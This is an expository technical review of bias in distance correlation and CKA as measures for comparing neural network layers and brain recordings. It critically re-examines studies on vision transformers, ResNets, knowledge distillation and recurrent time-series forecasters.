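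### Brain recordings and artificial networks

CKA compares tables of similarities instead of distances, and it has the same bias. Murphy, Zylberberg and Fyshe (2024), in *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks*, examined how much the bias matters in neuroscience, where recordings often have more measurement channels than stimuli. They first compared a 1,024 × 1,024 matrix of random numbers with other random matrices with 1,024 rows and 10 to 250,000 columns. Uncorrected CKA rose with the number of columns, while the version with U-centring stayed at zero. For unrelated random matrices, uncorrected CKA follows the formula given above for R², with n/p and n/q in place of n/4p and n/4q. The formula gives a CKA of about 0.07 at 10 columns and 0.71 at 250,000. At the same width and sample size, R² is inflated even more than CKA.

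In their main experiment, Murphy and colleagues compared the layers of two image classifiers, ResNet18 and CORnet-S, with brain recordings of people looking at photographs of objects. Three people had fMRI scans, which measure blood flow in small volumes of the brain called voxels, and the comparison used 720 images. Another three were recorded with MEG, which measures magnetic fields outside the head, and that comparison used 1,854 images. The researchers repeated each comparison with the images shuffled in the brain data only, and again with random numbers in place of the recordings.

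Both classifiers appeared to resemble both kinds of recording under uncorrected CKA, increasingly so in later layers. But the shuffled MEG data scored as high as the real MEG data, and the real fMRI data scored only slightly higher than the shuffled fMRI data. After correction, scores for the shuffled and random controls fell to zero, as did those for the real MEG data. The apparent match with MEG was therefore an artefact of the measure, although Murphy and colleagues note that cleaner recordings might still reveal a real one.

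After the bias was corrected, the fMRI data still gave a small positive score in some brain regions. The correction also revealed that early visual regions matched the classifiers' lower layers best and later regions matched the upper layers best, as previous studies had found by other methods. The uncorrected scores could not be compared fairly across regions because the regions differed in size, from an average of 112 voxels in one face-selective area to 997 in the primary visual cortex.

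Murphy and colleagues concluded that the correction makes CKA insensitive to the number of channels. Chun, Canatar and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Neural Representation Alignment from Sparsely Sampled Inputs and Features*, show that this holds only when the true similarity is zero. If two populations of neurons really are similar but the experimenter records only some of the neurons, the corrected score is too low. It shrinks by a factor of about

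$$\left(1+\frac{\gamma_x-1}{m_x}\right)^{-1/2}\left(1+\frac{\gamma_y-1}{m_y}\right)^{-1/2},$$

where $m_x$ and $m_y$ are the numbers of neurons recorded from the two populations. The participation ratio γ measures how many directions the activity really varies in. It equals $(\sum\lambda_i)^2/\sum\lambda_i^2$, where the λs are the variances along the principal components. If p units vary independently and equally, γ is p, and if all activity lies along one line, γ is 1. In a simulation with two perfectly aligned populations, a γ of 300 and 200 recorded neurons on each side, the formula gives a score of 0.40 instead of 1.

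Chun and colleagues found the same shortfall in recordings from two monkeys. Two separate sets of electrodes in the same brain region of one monkey should score close to 1, but the usual estimates were far lower and depended on the number of electrodes. Their estimator, which also corrects for unrecorded neurons, came close to 1 even with few electrodes.

A researcher who has the whole network can record every unit in a layer, so this problem arises mainly when someone keeps only a random subset to save memory. Using fewer units reduces the upward bias in an uncorrected score, but it can lower a corrected score for layers that are alike. The new estimator also can't be applied directly to distance correlation, because it relies on similarities that are sums over units, and a Euclidean distance is the square root of such a sum.

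### Nonlinear dependence in wide layers

Zhu and colleagues show that distance correlation can largely lose its ability to detect nonlinear dependence when vectors are wide and samples are small. Their theorem concerns the corrected estimate:

$$\mathrm{dCov}_n^2(X,Y)\approx\frac1\tau\sum_{i=1}^{p}\sum_{j=1}^{q}\mathrm{cov}_n^2(x_i,y_j),\qquad \tau=\sqrt{E\lVert X-X'\rVert^2\;E\lVert Y-Y'\rVert^2}.$$

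Here X′ and Y′ are independent copies of X and Y, and $\mathrm{cov}_n^2$ is an unbiased estimate of the squared covariance between one coordinate of X and one of Y. If every unit in one layer is uncorrelated with every unit in the other, the sum is 0 on average, even if the layers have a strong nonlinear dependence.

This again happens because the distances are nearly equal. Over a narrow range, the square root function is almost linear, so distances carry nearly the same information as squared distances. Distance correlation computed from squared distances detects only linear dependence.

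The theorem requires each unit's variance to stay above some positive minimum as the layer width $p$ grows, and its mean square to stay below some maximum. The squared distances must also concentrate around their mean fast enough, which requires the units within a layer to be only weakly dependent on one another. In one example that meets this condition, the units in each layer share some factors, but the fraction of the total variance due to those factors shrinks roughly as $1/\sqrt p$. The number of inputs $n$ must also be fixed or grow much more slowly than $p$. In another example, $n^2$ has to be small compared with $p$, so 1,000 inputs would require layers with far more than a million units.

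Few layers are that wide, but distance covariance starts to miss nonlinear dependence well before the conditions hold. Zhu and colleagues simulated vectors of independent normal coordinates and squared each coordinate to get a second set of vectors, so the first set determined the second exactly but had no linear correlation with it. With 60 samples and a 5 per cent false-alarm rate, the distance covariance test detected the dependence 99 per cent of the time for 5 coordinates and 35 per cent of the time for 30. HSIC with a Gaussian kernel detected it 36 per cent of the time for 30 coordinates. A test that summed the distance covariances of all pairs of coordinates detected it every time. That sum takes a million calculations for two layers of 1,000 units, though, and rotating the activations would change it.

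Weak dependence between units is also a doubtful assumption for neural networks. According to the manifold hypothesis, which Murphy and colleagues invoke for both brains and artificial networks, real data lie close to a surface with far fewer dimensions than the space around it. If 4,096 units all respond to the same three underlying quantities, adding more such units doesn't make the distances more equal, because the distances still depend on only those three quantities. In that case, the theorem's concentration condition fails, and distance correlation can remain sensitive to nonlinear dependence.

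The simulations give this reply some support. When neighbouring coordinates of the first vector had a correlation of 0.7, the detection rate for 30 coordinates rose from 35 to 82 per cent. The reply can also be tested for any particular layer, because the participation ratio, γ, can serve as an effective width. For normally distributed activations, the standard deviation of the squared distances is $\sqrt{2/\gamma}$ times their mean. Replacing p with γ also works in the formula for the upward bias. With 1,000 inputs, two unrelated layers that each have a γ of 20 would get an uncorrected R of about 0.27, even if each had 4,096 units. A low γ is only partly reassuring, however, because if a few strong directions dominate the distances, R will be sensitive to nonlinear dependence along those directions but may miss it in the rest of the layer.

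### Checks for a layer comparison

A study that reports distance correlation between layers should use the corrected estimate and state the number of inputs (per minibatch, if it averages over minibatches), the width of each layer and, preferably, the participation ratio. Repeating the calculation with half the inputs is a quick further check, since a score that rises noticeably with the smaller sample is probably still biased.

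Every comparison also needs a shuffled baseline, even with the corrected estimate. The corrected score for shuffled inputs should be close to 0. If it isn't, there is probably a mistake in the code or some structure in the order of the inputs. Random numbers are a poorer control than shuffled data. Murphy and colleagues generated random data with the same mean and standard deviation as each voxel, but uncorrected CKA still gave different scores for this data than for shuffled recordings, which keep the relationships between voxels.

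Shuffling can't show whether training produced the similarity. Even two networks with random weights compute their activations from the same images, so their layers depend on each other, and shuffling removes that dependence along with any that training added. To isolate the effect of training, a researcher has to run the same comparison on untrained networks with the same architecture and report both scores.

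Another control is to test networks trained on unrelated data. *Neural Correlates of Language Models Are Specific to Human Language* (Parra, 2025) compared language models with fMRI recordings of people reading 243 sentences. Each recording had about 200,000 dimensions. Parra used corrected CKA and a regression-based score, and the regression results held when 50 principal components replaced the full recordings. The regression analysis also included three models with a similar architecture trained on protein data instead of text, and for these models the match with the brain recordings disappeared. Parra also cites earlier work in which untrained language models showed some similarity to brain activity, which training then increased.

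## Comparing vision transformers, ResNets and distilled students

Zhen and colleagues won the best paper award at the 2022 European Conference on Computer Vision for their work on distance correlation. Much of it compares ResNets with vision transformers (ViTs), two families of image classifier that reach similar accuracy, to find out whether they represent images in similar ways. A ResNet is a convolutional network, so each layer combines values from small neighbourhoods of the image, and shortcut connections add the input of a group of layers to that group's output. A ViT cuts the image into square patches and turns each into a vector. From the first block onwards, it can update each patch's vector using information from every other patch.

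### Heat maps of whole networks

A layer heat map is a grid with a row for each layer of one network and a column for each layer of another, or of the same one. Each cell's colour shows the distance correlation between that row's layer and that column's layer. Zhen and colleagues used networks from a public library, already trained on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. They flattened each layer's output into one vector per image and computed the distances between these vectors for images in ImageNet's validation set.

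Zhen and colleagues used 63 layers from the transformer, a base-size ViT with patches of 16 × 16 pixels: the patch embedding, and the normalisation, attention and fully connected layers of every block. They also used all the convolutional layers and the final fully connected layer of each of three ResNets.

When the ViT's layers were compared with one another, they formed many small blocks of similar layers, and the early layers remained fairly similar to the late ones. Most of the ResNets had a few large blocks of more than 30 layers each, and their last few layers had very little in common with their early layers. (A ResNet-50 has 50 layers by this count, too few for two such blocks, so the description must apply mainly to deeper networks.) Between the ViT and the ResNets, similarity was high in the first sixth of the layers, then spread across many pairs of layers at different depths,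 and was lowest in the last few layers.

The high similarity between early layers is the least surprising result. These layers have done little to the image, so two photographs with very different pixels will probably be far apart in both networks. Untrained networks might show much the same similarity, but Zhen and colleagues don't report testing them.

The choice of layers may also affect the pattern. The ResNet lists contain almost only convolutions, while the ViT lists mix normalisation, attention and fully connected layers. In a ViT, the normalisation layers take as input the running total built up by the shortcut connections, and the attention and fully connected layers produce the amounts to be added to it. Alternating between totals and additions could give a finely divided grid even if the representation changed smoothly with depth.

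Differences in layer width could also distort the comparison. For 224 × 224 images, the first convolution of a standard ResNet has 802,816 flattened outputs, while the final layer has 1,000. Zhen and colleagues define distance correlation by the uncorrected formula, which inflates scores for wide layers, and they don't specify the estimator or minibatch size behind the heat maps. If they used the uncorrected formula, similarity could drop at the end partly because the bias is smaller there. They present distance correlation as a reasonable alternative to CKA, which an earlier study had used for the same comparison. But agreement between the two measures wouldn't rule out bias, because uncorrected CKA also inflates scores for wide layers.

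### Training two networks to differ

Another experiment by Zhen and colleagues gives better evidence that the score relates to how networks behave. An adversarial example is an image altered slightly to make a network misclassify it. Such images often fool other networks too, especially ones with the same architecture. The researchers trained networks in pairs. They added a penalty to the second network's training objective, equal to 0.05 times the distance correlation between the two networks' features just before the final layer. They then made adversarial examples for the first network and tested the second on them.

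The penalty improved accuracy on these images in all 30 combinations of network, attack method and attack strength. For ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes, accuracy under a medium-strength version of the stronger attack rose from 49.4 to 59.3 per cent, while accuracy on unaltered images fell from 89.1 to 87.6 per cent. The gain was smaller for ResNet-152 on ImageNet, where accuracy under the same attack rose from 53.5 to 56.1 per cent.

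So pushing the score down seems to make two networks fail on different images, but the experiment doesn't control for other effects of the penalty. The penalty might have made the second network more robust in general. Attacking that network directly would have helped to separate the two explanations.

### Class names as the target

A heat map can't show which network represents the classes better, so Zhen and colleagues also compared each network's features with the correct answers. They used the features just before the final fully connected layer, which are the classifier's input.

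They first tried one-hot labels (a 1 for the right class and 0 for all others) but rejected them as containing very little information. One-hot vectors put "cat" as far from "dog" as from "airplane". Small minibatches are also a problem, because a random minibatch of 64 validation images has 2,016 pairs, of which only two on average share a class. All the other label distances are equal, so the score depends on those two pairs, and about one minibatch in seven has no such pair.

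Zhen and colleagues therefore replaced each label with an embedding of the class name from BERT, a language model trained to fill in missing words. A network now scores well if it places images far apart when BERT places their class names far apart. They averaged the score over minibatches of the validation set.

The table shows the results next to each network's accuracy. Some results are ranges because several networks appear in more than one comparison.

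| Network | Accuracy | R² with class-name embeddings |
|---|---|---|
| ViT large | 85.68% | 0.045–0.046 |
| ViT base | 84.40% | 0.042–0.044 |
| ViT and ResNet-50 hybrid | 84.13% | 0.044 |
| ResNet-152 | 82.54% | 0.019–0.021 |
| ResNet-50 | 79.02% | 0.036–0.037 |
| DenseNet-121 | 75.57% | 0.026 |
| VGG-19 | 74.22% | 0.036–0.037 |
| ResNet-18 | 69.76% | 0.024–0.027 |

All the scores are low. For two jointly normal numbers, an R² of 0.04 corresponds to a Pearson coefficient of about 0.22. Zhen and colleagues conclude that the ViTs, which are the most accurate, also contain the most information, and that more accurate models usually, but not always, contain more information. Their exception is ResNet-152, which scores lower than ResNet-18 despite being 13 percentage points more accurate. VGG-19, an older convolutional network, is a smaller exception. It has the same score as ResNet-50 but is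 nearly five points less accurate.

Zhen and colleagues give no error bars, but the repeated entries are a rough substitute. The score of ResNet-18 against the class names doesn't depend on which network it is compared with, yet its five entries range from 0.024 to 0.027. Random minibatches would explain this spread. For wide, unrelated vectors and minibatches of 64, the corrected score has a standard deviation of about 0.023 per minibatch, or about 0.0008 after averaging over the 781 minibatches in the validation set. The gap of about 0.016 between ResNet-50 and ResNet-152 is much too large to be noise of this kind. But the repeats all use the same trained weights, so they don't show how much the score would vary between training runs of the same architecture.

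Changing the target also changes what the score measures. A layout with each class at a single point and all the points equally far apart is ideal for classification and scores 1 against one-hot labels. But it would score well below 1 against BERT's embeddings of the class names, because it doesn't place cats nearer to dogs than to airplanes. BERT's distances are themselves an imperfect guide to similarity in meaning, since its training didn't require similar things to have nearby embeddings. And ImageNet has separate classes for the bird and the machine called "crane", but an embedding of the word alone would be the same for both.

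### Removing one network from another

Two networks can both resemble the class names because they resemble each other. Partial distance correlation measures how much of the relationship between x and y remains after accounting for a third set of vectors, z. Székely and Rizzo (*Partial Distance Correlation with Methods for Dissimilarities*, 2013) modelled it on ordinary partial correlation, in which one predicts x and y from z by linear regression and correlates the residuals.

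This doesn't carry over directly to distance correlation, because the residuals from a linear regression of x on z usually still depend on z nonlinearly. Székely and Rizzo therefore do the subtraction on tables of distances. They use U-centring, the correction for small samples and wide layers, and prove that the difference between two U-centred tables is always the U-centred distance table of some set of n points in at most n − 2 dimensions, so the remainder can be treated as data. With ordinary double centring, the difference typically doesn't correspond to any set of points.

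Let $\tilde A$, $\tilde B$ and $\tilde C$ be the U-centred tables for x, y and z, and write $(\tilde A\cdot\tilde B)$ for the corrected squared distance covariance of x and y. The part of $\tilde A$ that remains after removing z is

$$P(x)=\tilde A-\alpha\,\tilde C,$$

where the number $\alpha$ is $(\tilde A\cdot\tilde C)$ divided by $(\tilde C\cdot\tilde C)$. The formula for $P(y)$ is the same with $\tilde B$ in place of $\tilde A$. This is the usual way to remove from one vector its component along another, with whole tables as the vectors. Partial distance correlation is the cosine of the angle between the two remainders:

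$$R^*(x,y;z)=\frac{(P(x)\cdot P(y))}{\sqrt{(P(x)\cdot P(x))\,(P(y)\cdot P(y))}}.$$

There is a shortcut that needs only the three pairwise scores. Scale each table to length 1, so that the products between them are the corrected scores $r_{xy}$, $r_{xz}$ and $r_{yz}$. The product of the remainders is then $r_{xy}-r_{xz}r_{yz}$, and their squared lengths are $1-r_{xz}^2$ and $1-r_{yz}^2$. So

$$R^*(x,y;z)=\frac{r_{xy}-r_{xz}\,r_{yz}}{\sqrt{1-r_{xz}^2}\,\sqrt{1-r_{yz}^2}}.$$

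This has the same form as the formula for ordinary partial correlation, but the r's here are on the scale of R², and the result can range from −1 to 1.

Zhen and colleagues used the method to remove one network from another and then compare the remainder with the class names. The table shows some of their results. The last column, which is not from their work, gives the similarity between the two networks, calculated from the other four values using the shortcut.

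| X | Y | X with names | X with names, Y removed | Y with names | Y with names, X removed | Implied R² between X and Y |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT base | ResNet-18 | 0.042 | 0.035 | 0.025 | 0.007 | 0.44 |
| ViT base | ResNet-50 | 0.043 | 0.028 | 0.036 | 0.017 | 0.51 |
| ViT base | ResNet-152 | 0.044 | 0.040 | 0.020 | 0.009 | 0.26 |
| ViT large | ViT base | 0.045 | 0.019 | 0.043 | 0.013 | 0.77 |
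| ResNet-50 | VGG-19 | 0.036 | 0.020 | 0.036 | 0.019 | 0.55 |
| ResNet-152 | ResNet-50 | 0.021 | 0.003 | 0.037 | 0.030 | 0.51 |

Removing ResNet-50 lowers the ViT's score from 0.043 to 0.028, while removing the ViT lowers ResNet-50's from 0.036 to 0.017. The ViT keeps about 65 per cent of its score and ResNet-50 keeps about 47 per cent. Each network has some resemblance to the class names that the other lacks, and the ViT has more of it.

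Within the ViT family, the smaller model also keeps 0.013 after the larger one is removed, although the larger is more accurate and the two are otherwise very similar. Some of what remains in any comparison may therefore be due to incidental differences in how two training runs arranged the images. Comparing two ResNet-50s trained from different random starting weights would be a good baseline, but Zhen and colleagues don't include this comparison, so it's hard to know how much of the ViT's 0.028 is due to its being a transformer.

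### R or R squared

Zhen and colleagues label these scores R², but their formula averages "dCor" over minibatches, and they define distance correlation with the final square root. They also define it with the uncorrected estimator. The published numbers are enough to infer what they probably computed.

If the scores are on the scale of R² and use the corrected estimator, the squares of two values in each row must add up to the same total as the squares of the other two. We can picture X and Y as two arrows in a plane, and the names as a third arrow that casts a shadow on that plane. The score of X with the names is the shadow's length along X, and the score of Y after removing X is the shadow's length at right angles to X. By Pythagoras, the squares of these two values add up to the shadow's squared length. The same is true of the other two values, with X and Y swapped.

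For the ViT and ResNet-50, 0.043² + 0.017² is 0.00214 and 0.036² + 0.028² is 0.00208. The two totals agree to within 5 per cent in all 14 of their comparisons, about as well as rounding to three decimal places allows. If the scores were R, one would have to square each of them before applying the formula, and the totals for this pair would then differ by about a third. (Strictly, each partial score also removes X or Y from the names, which calls for a small correction to both totals, but with scores this low it changes either total by less than 0.1 per cent.)

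The scores in both tables also seem too low for uncorrected estimates, so they are almost certainly corrected estimates of R². With minibatches of 64 and a participation ratio of 20 on each side, the uncorrected R² would be about 0.56 even for unrelated vectors. Minibatches would need around 2,000 images to bring that down to 0.04. The ViT's 0.043 is equivalent to an R of about 0.21, and ResNet-152's 0.020 to about 0.14.

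### Zero partial correlation and conditional independence

A partial score of 0 doesn't prove that X adds no information about the names once Y is known. Székely and Rizzo show with two examples that partial distance correlation doesn't measure this property, which is called conditional independence.

In the first, $Z_1$, $Z_2$ and $Z_3$ are independent normal numbers, with X = $Z_1+Z_3$, Y = $Z_2+Z_3$ and Z = $Z_3$. Once Z is known, X and Y are independent, because all that varies is $Z_1$ in one and $Z_2$ in the other. The pairwise R² values are 0.206 for X and Y and 0.432 for each of them with Z, so the partial score is

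$$\frac{0.2062-0.4319^2}{1-0.4319^2}\approx0.024.$$

In the second example, the partial score is exactly 0 even though the variables are not conditionally independent. Three jointly normal scalar variables have pairwise R² values of 0.04, 0.2 and 0.2, so the numerator of the score is 0.04 − 0.2 × 0.2 = 0. Their ordinary partial correlation is −0.025, and normal variables are conditionally independent only when it is 0.

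The first example suggests a rough way to judge the leftover scores. Suppose that the ViT, ResNet-50 and the names were three jointly normal numbers, that ResNet-50 had its observed similarity to each of the others, and that the ViT added nothing about the names beyond what ResNet-50 supplied. The ViT's leftover score would then be about 0.003. The observed score of 0.028 is well above that, as is the score of 0.017 in the reverse direction. For ResNet-152 after removing ResNet-50, the calculated and observed scores are both 0.003.

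A layer's output isn't a single normally distributed number, so this is only a guide. Still, it suggests that once ResNet-50's distances are accounted for, ResNet-152's distances bear little further resemblance to those between the class names. ResNet-152 may still contain extra information about the classes, and its higher accuracy suggests that it does.

Conditional distance correlation is designed to measure conditional independence. It is harder to work with because it varies with the conditioning variable z instead of giving one number. *DISCO* proposes estimators that are efficient enough to use in training, with the aim of removing unwanted bias from a model's predictions.

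### Does ResNet-152 hold less linguistic information?

Zhen and colleagues write that ResNet-50 contains more linguistic information than ResNet-152. They suggest that a network as deep as ResNet-152 can focus on local structures, which overwhelm the linguistic information or make it unnecessary.

If "information" means mutual information, their own accuracy figures make it hard to argue that ResNet-152 has little of it. A class determines its name, so (as long as no two classes have the same embedding) a layer's information about the embedding equals its information about the class. Fano's inequality gives a minimum for this from the error rate e of a classifier that reads the layer. For K equally common classes,

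$$I\ge\log_2K-h(e)-e\log_2(K-1),$$

where h(e) is the entropy in bits of a yes-or-no variable with probability e. With 1,000 classes the maximum is 9.97 bits. ResNet-152's error rate of 17.46 per cent guarantees at least 7.6 bits, and ResNet-50's rate of 20.98 per cent guarantees at least 7.1. These are only lower limits, so they don't prove that ResNet-152 has more information than ResNet-50. But they do show that it retains most of what there is to know about the class names, despite an R² of 0.02.

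The difference more likely comes from the geometry of the features. Both networks have 2,048 features at this layer, so width alone can't explain it. If a few strong directions in ResNet-152 vary for reasons unrelated to class, they would dominate the distances and lower the score while leaving the class easy to read from the features. The implied similarities between networks fit this explanation. ResNet-152 has an R² of only 0.26 with the ViT and 0.28 with ResNet-18, compared with 0.51 and 0.50 for ResNet-50. Its arrangement of the images is therefore unusual compared with other networks as well as with BERT. Zhen and colleagues' use of the word "overwhelm" is compatible with this explanation, since overwhelmed information can still be present.

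Depth is only one possible cause of the unusual geometry, and training may be another. Zhen and colleagues used ready-trained networks and don't describe how each one was trained. Training methods can make a large difference. When they trained a ResNet-152 for the adversarial experiment, for 40 epochs and without image augmentation, it reached 66.88 per cent accuracy, nearly 16 points below the ready-trained one. Label smoothing, a common training technique, moves a little of the target probability from the right class to all the wrong ones equally. This encourages a network to keep all classes equally far apart, which could weaken any resemblance to the distances between class names.

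Training ResNet-50 and ResNet-152 with the same method and several random seeds would help separate the effects of depth from those of the training method. Until someone does this, the comparison shows only that one particular ResNet-152 has an unusual layout, and doesn't establish that deeper ResNets hold less linguistic information.

### From scores to pictures

Zhen and colleagues also tried to show where in an image one network finds something that another doesn't. They used Grad-CAM, a method that colours the regions of an image that most affect a chosen output. It weights the activation map of each channel in a layer by how sensitive the output is to that channel. For the output, they used the distance correlation between the features and the class names instead of the usual class score.

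They then trained a ViT for 15 more epochs with a ResNet-18 held fixed, and rewarded the ViT for a high partial distance correlation with the names after removing the ResNet's contribution. In the images they show, the ViT afterwards focused more on the subject of the photograph, especially on parts the ResNet had ignored. This is suggestive, but the extra training also included the ordinary classification objective, and they don't report results for a ViT trained for the same time without the partial distance correlation term.

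Adhane, Dehshibi and colleagues (2024), in *On Explaining Knowledge Distillation*, adapted these tools to identify what a student network gains from its teacher in knowledge distillation. The student, usually a small network, learns from both the training data and a trained teacher. They compared the student with a base model, which has the same architecture but learns from the data alone.

UniCAM computes U-centred distance tables for a batch of images, one from the student and one from the base model at the same layer. It then subtracts from the student's table its projection onto the base model's table. The remainder is called the distilled features. Swapping the two models gives the residual features, which the base model has and the student doesn't. UniCAM then produces an image heat map for each set of features.

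The published formulas have a gap here. The remainder is a table with one row and one column per image, so each entry refers to a pair of images. The next formula treats the entries as positions within a single image and differentiates the class score with respect to them, but the network doesn't compute its class score from that table. Using the partial score as the output in Grad-CAM and tracing its gradient back to the layer would avoid the problem, and the code may do something like this.

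Adhane and colleagues quantify the visualizations by keeping the highlighted parts of each image, blurring the rest, and running the result through the network again. The feature similarity score is the distance correlation between the student's features and the base model's features on these images. The relevance score is the distance correlation between one network's features and BERT embeddings of the class names, as in Zhen and colleagues' experiment.

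They tested three distillation methods, in which the student imitates the teacher's outputs, attention maps or intermediate features. The main experiments used ResNet-50 for both teacher and student, so the teacher could also serve as the base model. The data sets were CIFAR-10 and ASIRRA, which has 25,000 photographs of cats and dogs. They also produced heat maps for photographs of diseased plant leaves. The table gives the relevance scores for the last of the network's four stages. The "whole layer" columns use ordinary Grad-CAM to choose the image regions, and the last two columns use UniCAM.

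| Data set | What the student imitates | Base model, whole layer | Student, whole layer | Residual features | Distilled features |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASIRRA | Outputs | 0.014 | 0.086 | 0.004 | 0.006 |
| ASIRRA | Attention maps | 0.014 | 0.058 | 0.008 | 0.010 |
| ASIRRA | Intermediate features | 0.014 | 0.095 | 0.001 | 0.026 |
| CIFAR-10 | Outputs | 0.042 | 0.059 | 0.009 | 0.011 |
| CIFAR-10 | Attention maps | 0.042 | 0.044 | 0.002 | 0.002 |
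| CIFAR-10 | Intermediate features | 0.042 | 0.079 | 0.002 | 0.015 |

Across all four stages, the student's whole-layer score was higher than the base model's in 23 of 24 cases, and distilled features scored higher than residual features in 21 of 24. Students that imitated intermediate features had the highest whole-layer scores in every stage. The students were also more accurate than the base models. In the heat maps, distilled features mostly fell on the animal or the diseased part of the leaf, and residual features more often fell on the background.

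Adhane and colleagues conclude that distillation helps a student learn relevant features and ignore irrelevant ones. The consistent results give this some support, but each network sees images masked according to its own heat map, so a student could score higher because its mask leaves more of the animal visible. Running both networks on the same images, masked and unmasked, would show how much of the gap comes from the masks.

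Embedding the class names with BERT also makes no difference to the ASIRRA scores. ASIRRA has only two classes, so the distance between labels is either 0 or one fixed number, as with one-hot labels, and distance correlation doesn't depend on the size of that number. The scores therefore measure only how strongly cats and dogs separate. They can't reflect the "semantic relationships" between labels that Adhane and colleagues give as the reason for using BERT.

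The feature similarity score is harder to interpret. It was lower in the early and middle stages than in the last one. Adhane and colleagues take this as a sign that in those earlier stages the students had learned relevant features the base model lacked, but a low score is equally consistent with a student having learned something useless. They acknowledge that similarity alone doesn't establish relevance, so they report the two scores together.

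Adhane and colleagues' last experiment tested distillation from a much larger teacher, which can leave the student worse than if it had learned alone. They distilled ResNet-101 into ResNet-18 directly, and also in two steps with ResNet-50 as a "teacher assistant". In the last of the network's four stages, the whole-layer relevance score was 0.0063 for the base model, 0.0052 for the directly distilled student and 0.0082 for the student with the assistant. The order was the same in the other three stages.

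That order is what one would expect if the assistant helps, but the scores differ by only 0.001 to 0.003. In Zhen and colleagues' experiment, repeated scores for a single network varied by up to 0.003 without any retraining. Adhane and colleagues report no measure of spread for their scores, though their five-fold cross-validation could have supplied one. The four stages agree, but they belong to the same trained networks, so they are not independent evidence. Adhane and colleagues propose using the scores to choose a teacher for a given student. For differences this small, the student's accuracy on new images would be a safer guide and would take less computation.

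## Tracking information loss in recurrent networks that forecast time series

A network that forecasts a time series by reading it one value at a time has to retain past values until it uses them. Salazar and Banerjee used distance correlation to find where recurrent networks fail at this. They concluded that the networks identify which past values matter but lose that information within five or six steps, so they forecast poorly when the important values lie far back. This claim is easier to check than most claims about image classifiers, because one can calculate the lowest possible forecast error for a series generated from a known formula.

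### One network over 20 time steps

They studied the Elman network, the simplest recurrent kind. It has a vector called the hidden state, which it updates each time it reads a value of the series:

$$h_t=f(Wx_t+Uh_{t-1}+b).$$

Here $x_t$ is the value at step t and f is the activation function, ReLU in the main experiments. The weights W, U and b are the same at every step. The network takes a window of 20 consecutive values, and a final layer forecasts the next value from a weighted sum of the entries of $h_{20}$.

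Salazar and Banerjee call the 20 hidden states "layers", although they are the states of one 64-unit layer at 20 time steps. For each step, they computed R between the hidden states for all the windows and the true next values. At step 1 the network has received only the value at lag 20, and by step 20 it has received every value up to lag 1, the one just before the target.

Most of their series were synthetic. An autoregressive series, AR(p), is a weighted sum of its own last p values plus new random noise. A moving-average series, MA(q), is a weighted sum of the current noise and the last q noise terms, which a forecaster never sees directly. (The published formula leaves out the current noise. This must be a slip, because an MA(1) series would then be pure noise, and the study reports an autocorrelation of about 0.5.) ARMA(p,q) combines the two. In a GARCH series, the size of the noise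 changes over time:

$$z_l=\sqrt{v_l}\,\varepsilon_l,\qquad v_l=\alpha_0+\sum_{i}\alpha_i z_{l-i}^2+\sum_{j}\beta_j v_{l-j}.$$

Large movements therefore tend to follow large movements, in either direction.

Each synthetic series had 4,000 values. The three real series were hourly oil temperatures from electricity transformers, solar power output every ten minutes, and daily returns of the NASDAQ Composite index. The researchers standardised every series to mean 0 and variance 1, trained on the first 80 per cent for 35 epochs, and tested on the rest. They repeated this 50 times for each series, training a new network each time.

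### The percentage-loss measure

Salazar and Banerjee measure loss as the percentage fall from the highest R at any step to the R at the last step:

$$\text{loss}=\frac{R_{\max}-R_{20}}{R_{\max}}.$$

The table gives some of their results. The error is the mean squared error on the test data, and always predicting the mean would give an error of about 1.

| Series | Highest R | R at last step | Loss | Forecast error |
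|---|---|---|---|---|
| AR(1) | 0.927 | 0.927 | 0% | 0.025 |
| AR(5) | 0.916 | 0.436 | 52% | 0.100 |
| AR(10) | 0.949 | 0.391 | 59% | 0.672 |
| AR(20) | 0.964 | 0.356 | 63% | 1.281 |
| MA(1) | 0.418 | 0.418 | 0% | 0.602 |
| MA(20) | 0.435 | 0.093 | 79% | 1.056 |
| ARMA(1,10) | 0.951 | 0.951 | 0% | 0.013 |
| ARMA(10,1) | 0.947 | 0.496 | 48% | 0.341 |
| GARCH(2,2) | 0.264 | 0.259 | 2% | 1.037 |
| Oil temperature | 0.923 | 0.923 | 0% | 0.040 |
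| NASDAQ | 0.123 | 0.114 | 7% | 1.499 |

For solar power, the error was 0.017 and R at the last step was 0.983. (The study's text gives lower last-step values for two of the real series, about 0.8 for oil temperature and 0.85 for solar power.)

Within both the AR and the MA series, information loss and error rise with the lag. Salazar and Banerjee take this as evidence that the network loses important inputs before it makes its forecast. For GARCH and NASDAQ, R is low at every step, so they conclude that the network failed to learn these series. They expect recurrent networks to do badly on any series whose variance changes over time.

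### Series that leave little to forecast

The GARCH result says almost nothing about the network. The variance $v_l$ depends only on the past, while $\varepsilon_l$ is new noise with mean zero. So whatever the past values were,

$$E[z_l\mid\text{past}]=\sqrt{v_l}\;E[\varepsilon_l]=0.$$

The best possible forecast is therefore always 0, and its error equals the variance of the series, which is 1 after standardising. The network's error was 1.037, with a standard deviation of 0.83 across runs, so its average error can't be distinguished from the best possible error.

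R is above zero here because a state that reflects recent volatility helps predict whether the next value will be far from zero, though not its sign. That information doesn't help forecast the value itself. Testing whether the network could learn changing variance would require training it to forecast the squared values.

Daily stock returns behave much like a GARCH series, and their autocorrelations in the study were close to zero. The study's uncorrected formula is biased upward, which may also have raised the NASDAQ scores. The formula gives an R of about 0.1 for two unrelated sets of 300 normally distributed numbers, the size of the NASDAQ test set, and would give about 0.05 for sets of 1,200, the size of the training set. The error of 1.499 is harder to explain, but the last fifth of the series may have been unusually volatile, or the network may have fitted noise.

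The low R for moving-average series also comes mainly from the series. The correlation plots suggest that each one has a single coefficient θ, at its longest lag. Its autocorrelation at that lag is θ/(1+θ²), which can't exceed 0.5. For normal numbers that limits R to 0.45, so the reported peaks of 0.42 to 0.44 are close to the maximum. (This also confirms that the scores are R and not R².)

The lowest possible error for MA(1) with 20 inputs is about 0.52, so the network's 0.602 is a fairly good result. For MA(20), only the oldest value in the window is useful. The best forecast is half that value, with an error of 1 − 0.5² = 0.75. The network's error of 1.056 is no better than always forecasting the mean, so it failed on this series.

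### Comparing windows of different sizes

Salazar and Banerjee also made layer heat maps, inspired by those for vision networks, with the time steps of one recurrent network along each axis. One of them compares networks that read 6 and 10 values of an AR(8) series,

$$z_l=0.8\,z_{l-8}+\varepsilon_l.$$

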